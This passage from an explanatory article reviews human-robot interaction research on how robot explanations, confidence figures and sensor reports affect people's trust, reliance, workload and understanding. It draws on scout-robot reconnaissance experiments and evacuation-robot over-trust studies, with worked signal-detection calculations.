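# How Robot Explanations Affect Human Trust, Workload and Understanding

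## What it means for a robot to explain itself, and how the effects are measured

A household robot that stops halfway through its chores and drives out of the room could seem to be malfunctioning. If it announces that its battery is low and that it is going to its charging station, an onlooker knows why it left and can expect it back. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) uses a robot on its way to the charger as its standard scene, because a pretest showed that this scene brought out the difference between clear and unclear behaviour.

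An explanation is information a robot gives about why it acts, what it perceives, how sure it is or what it expects to happen. Robots and other autonomous systems work near people in homes, factories and traffic. Engineers add explanations because people nearby cannot see the sensor readings and computations behind much of what these systems do. Researchers in human-robot interaction test how explanations affect people's trust in the robot, the effort they have to make and their understanding of how it works. The experiments are meant to show whether an explanation helps people rely on a robot when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, or only makes them more willing to go along with it.

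Transparency, a broader term than explanation, is the extent to which a person can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Explanations can provide it, but so can a visible path or a well-placed indicator light. Designers of operators' displays grade transparency into levels. Definitions of the term vary, however. Angelopoulos and colleagues found one that equates transparency with predictability, another that equates it with the user's understanding of the robot's abilities and intentions, and a third that equates it with the robot giving explanations. Under the third, explanations make a robot transparent by definition, so researchers who adopt it cannot test whether they do.

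### Trust and reliance, feeling and knowing

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, supplied the field's dominant definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows, such as leaving a task to the robot or acting on its advice. Compliance is the share of a robot's recommendations or instructions that a person follows, and it is the part of reliance that experimenters can count most easily.

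How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

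Over-trust means trusting or following a robot more than its ability warrants, and under-trust means trusting or using it less than its ability warrants. Lee and See give an example of each from ordinary automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

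Understanding needs a similar distinction between subjective understanding, which is how well people feel they understand the robot, and objective understanding, which is how well they predict or describe its behaviour when tested. The two can differ because people can be confident in a wrong mental model. A mental model is a person's working picture of what the robot can do, how it decides and when it fails, and people form one whether or not anyone explains anything.

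Feeling able to predict a robot is easily mistaken for being able to predict it, as in the questionnaire that Angelopoulos and colleagues developed with 1,223 participants. One of its 26 items reads "I feel confident in predicting the robot's next moves." In one experiment, 322 people saw pictures of the charging-station scene that independently varied three things between low and high: how well the robot explained itself, how easily an onlooker could read its behaviour, and how predictable it was. Better explanation raised the ratings on the predictability items, and the effect was if anything larger than that of predictability itself (partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation an effect accounts for, was 0.12 against 0.07). Perhaps the explanations did make the robot easier to predict, but the ratings cannot confirm this because nobody in the experiment had to predict anything.

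Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. It concerns the current situation, whereas a mental model concerns the robot in general. A person can know exactly how a delivery robot picks its routes and still fail to notice that it has stopped in a doorway. Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to the person's capacity. An explanation can lower workload by sparing people some guesswork, but it can also raise it because it takes time to hear or read.

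### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended.

Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, applied this scheme to what a factory robot might tell a co-worker. For purpose, the robot states that it can lift and move parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense whether a person is in its workspace. For process, it states that it decides what to move from pre-programmed schedules and cannot move anything outside them. For performance, it states, "I correctly place items I move 90% of the time." The co-worker can use the 90% figure to estimate how often the robot will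 misplace an item, but not to predict which item. The statement about the workspace may well prevent an injury, even though it contains no number.

People also infer one kind of information from another. Someone who sees a machine perform well tends to assume that its methods are sound, and someone who knows what a machine is for will guess how well it performs. Lee and See expect trust to hold up better when it rests on several kinds of information than on one, and to suffer when those kinds conflict. Sanneman and Shah add that a robot may be good at its task but bad at explaining its behavior. For example, a camera system can classify objects accurately, and report that accuracy correctly, but explain poorly what drove a classification or where it is likely to go wrong.

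Trust can be global or local. Sanneman and Shah imagine a semi-autonomous car trained on plenty of data from highways and little from cities. The car's average number of miles between failures helps a driver set a global level of trust, which is a starting point on roads new to both the driver and the car. Local trust is the driver's trust in the car in a specific situation, such as on the current street. A driver who trusts the car equally everywhere could have the right level of trust on average but still trust it too little on the highway and too much in the city. Lee and See call the ability to distinguish between functions and moments in this way specificity. They distinguish it from resolution, which is how finely trust reflects differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust.

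Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the robot can do, both overall and in the case at hand. Sanneman and Shah hold that explanations should aim for calibrated trust, and should raise trust only where the robot deserves more of it. An explanation therefore succeeds if it makes a user trust a weak robot less.

### Four outcomes of advice

When a robot gives advice, researchers can measure calibration by counting how often people accept or reject right and wrong advice. Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice are good decisions. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

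Suppose an inspection robot advises a technician whether to replace or leave each of 100 machine parts, and it is right about 80 and wrong about 20. The technician works through the same 100 parts under three conditions. In the first, the robot gives no explanation. In the second, it gives one that merely persuades: it is fluent, confident and equally convincing whether the robot is right or wrong. In the third, it gives one that informs, for instance by showing which measurement the advice depends on.

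| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 70 | 78 | 88 |
| Compliance | 70% | 94% | 76% |
| Ability to tell right from wrong (d′) | 0.67 | 0.36 | 2.12 |
| Leaning (c; negative = towards accepting) | −0.34 | −1.46 | −0.22 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a set of methods for measuring how well someone separates a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a way to study people who have to catch an AI system's errors, because it separates sensitivity, how well they detect the errors, from response bias, how ready they are to report one. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the same idea to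 advice. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. Then

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 75% gives about 0.67 and 90% about 1.28.

Without an explanation, the technician's hit rate is 60/80, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 10/20, or 50%, so d′ is 0.67 − 0, or 0.67. The persuasive explanation raises the hit rate to 95% and the false alarm rate to 90%, so d′ is 1.64 − 1.28, or 0.36. With the informative explanation, the hit rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 20%, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, or 2.12.

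So the persuasive explanation raises the number of good decisions from 70 to 78 while nearly halving the technician's ability to tell good advice from bad. The whole gain comes from accepting more advice from a robot that is usually right; a technician who accepted everything unread would make 80 good decisions. If the robot were right only half the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, persuasion would cut good decisions from about 62 in 100 to about 52. It increases good decisions only when the robot is right more than two times in three. In the original case, persuasion leads the technician to accept 16 more right recommendations and eight more wrong ones, so it does net harm if following a wrong recommendation is more than twice as harmful as ignoring a right one. Total accuracy reveals none of these problems, and the persuasive explanation ranks first on compliance.

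The example ignores the fact that a technician who would have replaced the part anyway has not relied on the robot by agreeing with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 of them dealt with this by having people decide first, see the advice and then decide again. This design lets researchers measure how often people who started out wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who started out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. Berger and colleagues likewise compute hits and false alarms only from cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice.

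Their results suggest that real advice-takers discriminate poorly. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on matters such as skin lesions, faked videos and hotel reviews, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. By the formula above, those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4, close to the persuasive case in the example, but these people leaned the other way and rejected too much advice. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 conditions with explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination or greater acceptance in them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports an experiment with results closer to the persuasive column. Explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people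 corrected wrong advice no more often with them (37.7% of the time, against 40.0% without), and the push towards following the advice showed no detectable difference between right and wrong cases. These studies used AI advisers on screens. A robot's physical presence in the same space as the person might change the size of such effects, but the same calculation applies.

### The instruments and their weaknesses

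Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, group measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Self-report is the most common, and it usually asks people how much they agree with a list of statements. These lists differ a good deal. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of robot studies, found that 26.5% used questions written for that study and 20.6% used validated instruments, which makes trust scores hard to compare across studies. Even validated scales can measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two of them. One asks people to estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and the other includes the statement "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy." An explanation could easily change people's estimate of the robot's reliability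 without changing how uneasy they feel.

Trust scores also have no inherently correct value. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, surveyed 938 people about police facial recognition and biometric payment to try to attach verbal labels to score ranges on one trust scale. They treat "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign and consider moderate to high trust desirable, but stress that the interpretation depends on the system and its use. An experimenter therefore cannot tell whether a rise from 4 to 5 on a questionnaire is desirable without a record of how well the robot performs.

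Such scores only partly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. People who stated higher reliance also used the AI's explanations somewhat more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes earlier experiments with larger gaps between what people reported and what they did, including one whose researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox" for this result.

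Compliance logs replace the questionnaire with a record of each recommendation and what the person did with it, so nobody has to interrupt the task. But many different states of mind can produce the same entry. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* gives the example of two people who both decide to rely on a machine, only one of whom thinks it is trustworthy. Workload and risk also affect the decision to rely, as *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* points out, so an overburdened operator may hand over tasks to a robot regardless of trust. Unless the log also records whether each recommendation was right, it provides only the compliance row of the table above.

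In a dual-task experiment, people supervise the robot while doing something else, such as responding to signals on a second screen. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that people usually respond faster on the side task when they trust the system, because they spend less attention on checking it. Researchers therefore use speed on the side task to measure both trust and spare mental capacity. When an explanation makes people faster, it may have made supervising the robot easier, or it may have led them to check the robot less. Researchers can tell which happened only by looking at how many of the robot's errors people caught.

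The standard instrument for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand (time pressure), along with their performance, effort and frustration. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of all papers at the 2024 CHI conference, the main venue for research on human-computer interaction, used it. The original procedure also weights the six ratings by their importance to the individual. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites work that found the weighting redundant because weighted and unweighted scores correlate highly. It also cites a warning that the total can hide its components. This matters particularly for explanations, because a robot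 that talks more could raise mental demand and lower frustration by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. And because people give the ratings after the task, an explanation that came at the worst possible moment may have little effect on them.

Eye tracking and bodily signals follow a person from moment to moment, unlike a questionnaire given afterwards. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that these measures usually need special hardware, but interpreting them is the harder problem. An operator who seldom looks at a robot may trust it or may be busy. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes how researchers have read a fall in skin conductance as a sign of both lower mental load and higher trust. On its own, then, such a fall can hardly show whether an explanation made the work easier or made the worker complacent.

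Measuring objective understanding requires a test. The experimenter describes or shows a new situation, asks the participant to predict what the robot will do or whether it will succeed, and compares the prediction with what happens. The results depend heavily on which situations are chosen. If people can predict the robot's behaviour from common sense alone, everyone passes and the explanation seems to have had no effect. If the test contains no failures, people can pass without knowing when the robot will fail, which is the part of the mental model they most need. To measure situation awareness, experimenters can pause a simulation and ask people what is happening and what will happen next, but this interrupts the task.

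### Does explanation raise trust?

Explanations are usually expected to raise trust, and Sanneman and Shah observe that designers often give this as the reason for including them. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies of AI systems in general, selected from 1,305 records published from 2017 to 2024. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call this correlation moderate in their abstract but weak in their results section, based on the cut-offs given there. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would produce. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of this variation reflects real differences between studies, was 78%.

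The link between explanations and trust is real but small, and it varies with the setting. The correlation does not show whether the link is desirable. If every explanation in the 90 studies had calibrated trust perfectly, trust would have risen in the studies with capable systems and fallen in those with poor ones, and the pooled figure would have depended on how many of each the researchers built. If every explanation had been merely persuasive, trust would have risen in all the studies. A modest positive average with a wide spread is consistent with either case, or a mixture of the two. Most of the studies (60 of the 90) measured trust by survey or questionnaire, and a trust score alone cannot distinguish deserved trust from over-trust.

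Sanneman and Shah recommend pairing a trust scale with a behavioural measure such as reliance or compliance. This improves on a trust scale alone only if experimenters include cases in which the robot is wrong and count them separately. In the invented example, the persuasive explanation raises compliance by 24 points and the informative one by 6. If trust scores rose in proportion to compliance, the persuasive explanation would appear four times as effective on both measures.

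## A scout robot that reports its confidence or its sensor readings

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) gave some people a simulated robot that was always right and gave others one that was sometimes wrong because of a faulty camera. They also varied what the robots told people, so they could compare the effects of explanations from reliable and unreliable robots.

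In a reconnaissance mission simulated in a web browser, a person and a robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot enters each building first, using a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect gunmen and a microphone that listens to conversations. It declares the building safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting the gear on takes 30 seconds, and so does taking it off. If the person meets a threat without it, they die in the simulation and the team has to restart the search of the whole town. The person learns whether the robot was right by going in, with or without the gear.

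### From a decision model to sentences

The robot uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to choose what to declare. A POMDP is a mathematical model for making decisions when sensors give an incomplete and unreliable picture of the world. Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for each of the model's six components.

| Component | What it contains for the scout robot | Example sentence |
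|---|---|---|
| States | The facts about the town, such as whether a building holds gunmen, some of them hidden from the robot | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Actions | Moving to a building, declaring it safe or declaring it dangerous | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each action is to lead to each outcome, such as an injured partner | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" (on entering without gear) |
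| Observations | What the sensors report | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Observation probabilities | How often each sensor reports correctly | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Rewards | The value of searched buildings and a healthy partner, less the cost of time | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

The robot estimates the probability that a building contains a threat and updates it after each sensor reading. For each declaration it could make, it computes how likely its partner is to get hurt and how long the search will take. It weights these outcomes by their rewards and makes the declaration with the highest expected total reward.

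A companion paper, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, gives the arithmetic behind the sentences. The confidence figure is the probability that the declaration is true. The injury figure is

P(injury) = Σ b(s) × P(injury | s, no gear)

where s runs through the possible states of the building and b(s) is the probability that the robot assigns to each. Programmers still have to write phrases such as "armed gunmen" for every new task, but the numbers come from the same calculation that drives the robot's behaviour.

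An invented case shows how sensor readings turn into a confidence figure. Suppose that one building in five contains gunmen, and that the robot's model has its camera missing gunmen 30% of the time and never reporting any who are not there. The camera sees nobody. The probability of gunmen falls from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) = 7%

Now suppose the microphone picks up a conversation, and that conversations sound suspicious in 60% of buildings with gunmen and 10% of those without. A friendly conversation lowers the probability of gunmen to 3%, so a robot that declared the building safe would report 97% confidence. A suspicious conversation raises the probability to 31%, so the robot's confidence that the building is safe would drop to 69%.

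The faulty robot in the experiment worked in much this way. Its camera could not detect gunmen, so every error it made was to declare a dangerous building safe. Its other sensors still worked and sometimes contradicted the camera, which lowered the robot's confidence in its wrong declaration.

### Why a number helps

When a scout robot reports only "safe," that report depends on both the probability of danger and how the robot weighs injury against delay. A person who weighs injury and delay differently needs to know the probability itself.

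A person who wears the gear loses 60 seconds, whatever is inside the building. If we assume that an injury loses them 600 seconds, the expected loss without gear is 600 seconds times the probability of danger, which exceeds 60 seconds when that probability is above 10%. If the robot declares a building safe with 78% confidence, the chance of danger is 22% and the expected loss without gear is 132 seconds, so the person should still put the gear on. At 95% confidence the expected loss is only 30 seconds and it makes sense to go straight in, but the person couldn't tell the two cases apart if the robot said only "safe".

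The right response to a given confidence figure depends on how much time the gear takes and how much an injury loses. *Is It My looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) used a version of the mission in which the gear took 40 seconds in all and an injury lost three minutes. Wearing the gear then saves time on average only if the chance of danger is above 40/180, or about 22%, so when the robot reports that it is "78% confident" of safety, the two choices are almost equal.

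Sensor readings can support the same decision without a confidence figure. If the camera detects no gunmen but the microphone picks up an unfriendly conversation, a careful person puts on the gear. Unlike a confidence figure, the readings also give some indication of which sensor is at fault.

### Results for the faulty and the perfect robot

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the 140 with complete records. Each person did three missions with one of six robots. All six robots announced whether a building was safe or dangerous. Two gave no explanation, two added their confidence, and two added the readings of all three sensors. Felt understanding in the table below is the average agreement with statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process".

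| | Faulty robot: no explanation | Faulty: confidence | Faulty: sensor readings | Perfect robot: no explanation | Perfect: confidence | Perfect: sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Trust in ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
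| Felt understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 5.53 | 6.27 |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except compliance, and they did not differ significantly from each other. With the perfect robot, no difference was significant. However, its groups had only 21 to 30 people each, so the rise in completed missions from 77.4% to 94.7% could be a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

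Compliance with the faulty robot rose by ten points when it stated its confidence, but that could mean people followed it more whether it was right or wrong. The group averages allow a rough estimate of how often they accepted each kind of advice. For the perfect robot, compliance and correct decisions are identical, so wearing gear in a safe building must have counted as an error. Wang and colleagues put the faulty robot's error rate at 16.7%. Together, these figures imply that people accepted about 78% of its right advice and 57% of its wrong advice when it gave no explanation, and about 96% and 28% when it stated its confidence. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) rose from about 0.6 with no explanation to 2.3 with a confidence figure and about 1.8 with sensor readings. These are estimates from group averages, and people who died and started again faced some buildings twice,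 but the improvements in accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice are both large.

The comparison has two weaknesses, both evident from the companion paper, which covers the same groups and one more condition. The groups without explanations belonged to an earlier round of the study, and every incomplete record came from someone whose robot gave explanations. Wang and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of the four groups that received confidence figures or three sensor readings, and only 81 of those 100 remain in the analysis. If the less careful people dropped out, the explanations look better than they are. But dropouts cannot account for the whole result. If all six people missing from the group that received confidence figures from the faulty robot had failed every mission, that group would still have completed about 74% of its missions, against 52.2% without explanations.

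Participants also filled in the NASA workload questionnaire after each mission, but neither paper reports the scores, so it is unclear whether reading the explanations added to their workload.

### Is the faulty robot's trust score deserved?

Without explanations, people rated their trust in the perfect robot 2.08 points higher than in the faulty one. The gap was 0.50 when both robots gave sensor readings and only 0.03 (6.18 against 6.15) when both stated their confidence, even though stating confidence improved people's decisions.

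Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem problematic, since they wanted explanations to calibrate trust, not increase it. They argue that explanations made the robot more useful. It made just as many errors, but people could anticipate many of them. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people read an explanation before they started work. That explanation raised trust but could not help anyone spot a particular error, so it served more or less as an excuse.

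The extra condition in the companion paper supports them. In that condition, the faulty robot reported only the readings from its weapons sensor and camera. When the camera missed a gunman, there was no microphone reading to contradict it, and people still did not know whether to wear the gear. They completed 43.0% of their missions and rated their trust at 4.28, both slightly below the figures for no explanation, so the added information did not increase trust.

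Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017) found more support in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, which analysed how 105 people behaved around the faulty robot's errors. Those who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next, correct one reported more trust than people with any other pattern, including those who had followed both. Trust also correlated with a person's share of correct decisions, at 0.26 in the first mission, 0.35 in the second and 0.54 in the third. It did not correlate with compliance in the first mission, and that correlation never rose above 0.28 in later missions. Wang and colleagues suggest that trust may have more to do with understanding when the robot is right than with confidence that it is right.

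The objection is that the questionnaire asked about the robot's ability. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reproduce its items in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, including whether the robot is well qualified for the job and whether its camera can make accurate readings. An explanation does not fix a broken camera, and the faulty robot was useful only because a person decided whether to act on its declaration. A commander using these trust scores to choose which of the two robots should clear buildings on its own would have no reason to prefer the one that never errs.

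Gurney and colleagues also found reason to doubt that people rate the robot purely on its usefulness. They reanalysed data from the same experiment, where the robot's readings and recommendations were scripted. People with the same robot therefore got different results only because they made different choices. Among people who had the same type of robot and followed its recommendations equally often, those who made ten percentage points more correct decisions rated it about 0.3 points higher on benevolence and 0.2 points higher on integrity. Benevolence covers statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare", which have little to do with how well the person decides. Gurney and colleagues interpret this as a bias in which people credit the robot for outcomes they brought about themselves.

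Higher trust among people who did well can therefore be read charitably or uncharitably, and the correlations don't show which reading is right. The charitable reading seems right in this case, since people did get better at knowing which recommendation to follow. But the trust score became less informative as a rating of the robot overall. In Sanneman and Shah's terms, local trust improved while global trust stopped tracking ability.

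The scores for understanding raise a similar problem. People who received only a confidence figure from the faulty robot rated their understanding of its decision-making at 5.51, compared with 3.66 for those who received no explanation. Yet a percentage doesn't show how the robot arrived at it. Wang and colleagues call this concerning and note that their first experiment did not test what people actually understood.

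### A robot dog, and a robot that admits mistakes

In the 2018 experiment, Wang and colleagues had 61 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, work with eight robots in turn, one per mission. Each mission covered 15 buildings, and every robot was wrong about three of them. The robots differed in whether they stated their confidence, whether they looked like a dog or a machine on wheels, and whether they admitted each mistake and promised to learn from it.

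Confidence figures again improved decisions, from 69% correct to 85.1%, but this time compliance fell, from 89.3% to 78.9%. Wang and colleagues point out that the lower figure is close to the robot's actual accuracy of 80%. That match proves little by itself, since a person who followed 79% of the recommendations at random would have made the correct decision only about 67% of the time. It matters more which recommendations the cadets stopped following. The averages imply that they accepted practically all the wrong advice when the robot gave no confidence figure and about a third of it when it did, while their acceptance of right advice rose slightly. People also became better at separating good advice from bad in the 2016 experiment, even though compliance rose there.

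The cadets reported less trust in the robot they followed more often. They rated their trust in the robot that gave no explanations at 2.99 out of 7, yet followed it nearly nine times in ten. Their trust in the robot that stated its confidence averaged 5.07, but they followed it less. Wang and colleagues suggest that following wrong advice led to bad outcomes, which lowered the ratings afterwards.

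To test understanding, Wang and colleagues asked the cadets which of the robot's components needed repair. The average score was 0.414 out of 1 without confidence figures and 0.275 with them, although cadets who saw the figures rated their own understanding higher, at 3.65 out of 7 compared with 2.75. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets who had a number to go by may have stopped asking where the recommendation came from, while the others had to work out what was wrong with the robot. The lower understanding may be acceptable for a partner who only has to decide about gear, but it would be a problem for whoever has to fix the robot.

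Wang and colleagues expected people's trust in real dogs to carry over to the dog-like robot, but after the first mission cadets trusted it less than the machine-like robot (3.58 against 4.39). From the second mission on, the difference was no longer significant. Admitting mistakes had no significant effect on any measure. When the robot gave no confidence figure, trust was higher with admissions (3.13) than without (2.86), but the difference fell just short of significance. The robot said it would update its algorithms after the mission, but the cadets then moved on to another robot and never saw it do so.

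### Robots that learn on the job

A robot that learns is harder to explain because its behaviour changes. Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, put such a robot into the same sort of mission. It used reinforcement learning, adjusting its choices by trial and error according to the rewards they brought. To explain itself, it converted its current policy into a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about its sensor readings. The path through the tree was the reason it gave for a recommendation, such as a chemical reading that led to "dangerous". After an outcome, the robot compared the new tree with the old one and told its partner what had changed, or that it would recommend the same thing if it got the same readings.

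In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney and colleagues report that people complied more and made more correct decisions when the robot explained both its decisions and its learning than when it explained only its decisions or gave no explanation. Most of the extra compliance was with recommendations to go in without gear.

*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), which analysed 148 participants from this study, reports that the robot made five mistakes in 45 buildings, two of them deadly. Because the robot was usually right, the gain could have come just as easily from participants following it more readily as from their judging its recommendations better. The study did not include a less accurate robot, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

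The same analysis bears on whether a robot could tailor its explanations to each person. Before their missions, people in three of the group's studies completed a 12-item questionnaire on how readily they trust others in general. Their scores did not predict whether they would follow the robot's first recommendation in any of the studies, and in the study of the learning robot, higher scores went with slightly less compliance overall. Early behaviour was a better predictor in that study. People who followed the first recommendation complied about 12 percentage points more often afterwards, and those who followed the recommendation right after the robot's first mistake complied about 19 points more often. To identify a sceptical partner early, a robot would do better to track the person's first few decisions than to use a survey, though it would still need to check whether the scepticism was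 justified.

### When the stated confidence is itself wrong

In the 2016 and 2018 experiments, the robot's confidence tended to drop when it was wrong, because a working sensor contradicted the broken one. The experiments therefore show benefits only for a robot whose confidence partly reflects its errors. The accuracy of a confidence figure depends on the model that produces it, including the model's assumptions about how well the sensors work.

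In the case where the invented building's camera sees nobody and the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation, suspicion is warranted if the camera is actually blind, because its clear image is then worthless and the true chance of gunmen is 60%. If the robot's model puts the camera's miss rate for gunmen at 30%, the robot would report 69% confidence that the building is safe. That is far too high, but it is noticeably lower than the 97% the robot would report after a friendly conversation, and someone using the 10% threshold would still put on the gear. If the model puts the miss rate at only 1%, the robot would report about 99% confidence, and the same person would go in without the gear.

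A confidence figure can be too high and still be useful if it is lower when the robot is wrong than when it is right. Partners who see the outcome after every building can learn their own cut-off. Wang and colleagues give the example of ignoring any recommendation made with less than 75% confidence. Someone who meets the robot only once has no such record and must take the number at face value. If the robot reports high confidence in every case, even experienced partners cannot learn a cut-off, and the figure serves only to persuade them to trust the robot.

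A robot can also report too little confidence. If it is always right but reports being 78% sure, it invites unnecessary caution. Compliance with the perfect robot was 87.8% when it gave confidence figures and 93.4% when it gave no explanations, which is consistent with this effect, though the difference was not significant.

As one remedy, Wang and colleagues proposed adding the possibility of a sensor failure to the robot's model, so that each threat the camera misses lowers the robot's confidence in the camera. Suppose the model starts with a 10% probability that the camera has failed and will miss every gunman, and assumes that a working camera misses 30% of them. The probability that the camera has failed rises to 27% after one missed gunman, 55% after two and 80% after three. The robot can make this correction only once it learns of a miss, which in these missions happens only after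 its partner has gone in.

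## Evacuation robots that people follow past the exit

The scout robot's partners searched building after building and learned after each one whether the robot had been right. By contrast, someone escaping a fire chooses a route once, within seconds, and can't test it first. A robot could help with that choice. People tend to leave by the door they came in through, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, and many die where crowds jam, as in the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people. But people who follow a robot without question are in danger if it leads them the wrong way. Alan Wagner, a robotics researcher, and his colleagues have tested what people do when the robot guiding them has just got lost.

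### A staged fire at Georgia Tech

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm at the Georgia Institute of Technology for *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. In the conference room, the volunteer closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot stood in the smoke, lit with red LEDs, its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had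 come in through was in another direction and marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes before. The researchers then tested worse failures on 16 more people. In one variant, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer it had broken down. In another, with six people, the robot pointed during the alarm to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of the six still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit.

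The researchers had expected the opposite because of their earlier experiments on screens. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way through a maze with the option of a robot guide, and about half of them reported less trust after the robot performed badly. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, used an on-screen office and nearly the same scenario as the staged fire. A robot leads the way to a meeting room, an alarm goes off, and the person has 30 seconds to get out. In that emergency, 71% of people followed the robot if it had taken a direct route to the meeting room, compared with 24% if it had taken a detour.

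The group had only 13 people, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Even if three quarters of all such people would follow a robot that makes mistakes, all 13 people in a group would follow it only about one time in 40.

In the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit, so its advice was not wrong, and the term "over-trust" needs some care. The researchers use it because the robot's record gave people no reason to prefer its exit to the one they already knew. The dark room is a clearer case of over-trust, but only six people took part in that variant.

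### Reasons with nothing in them

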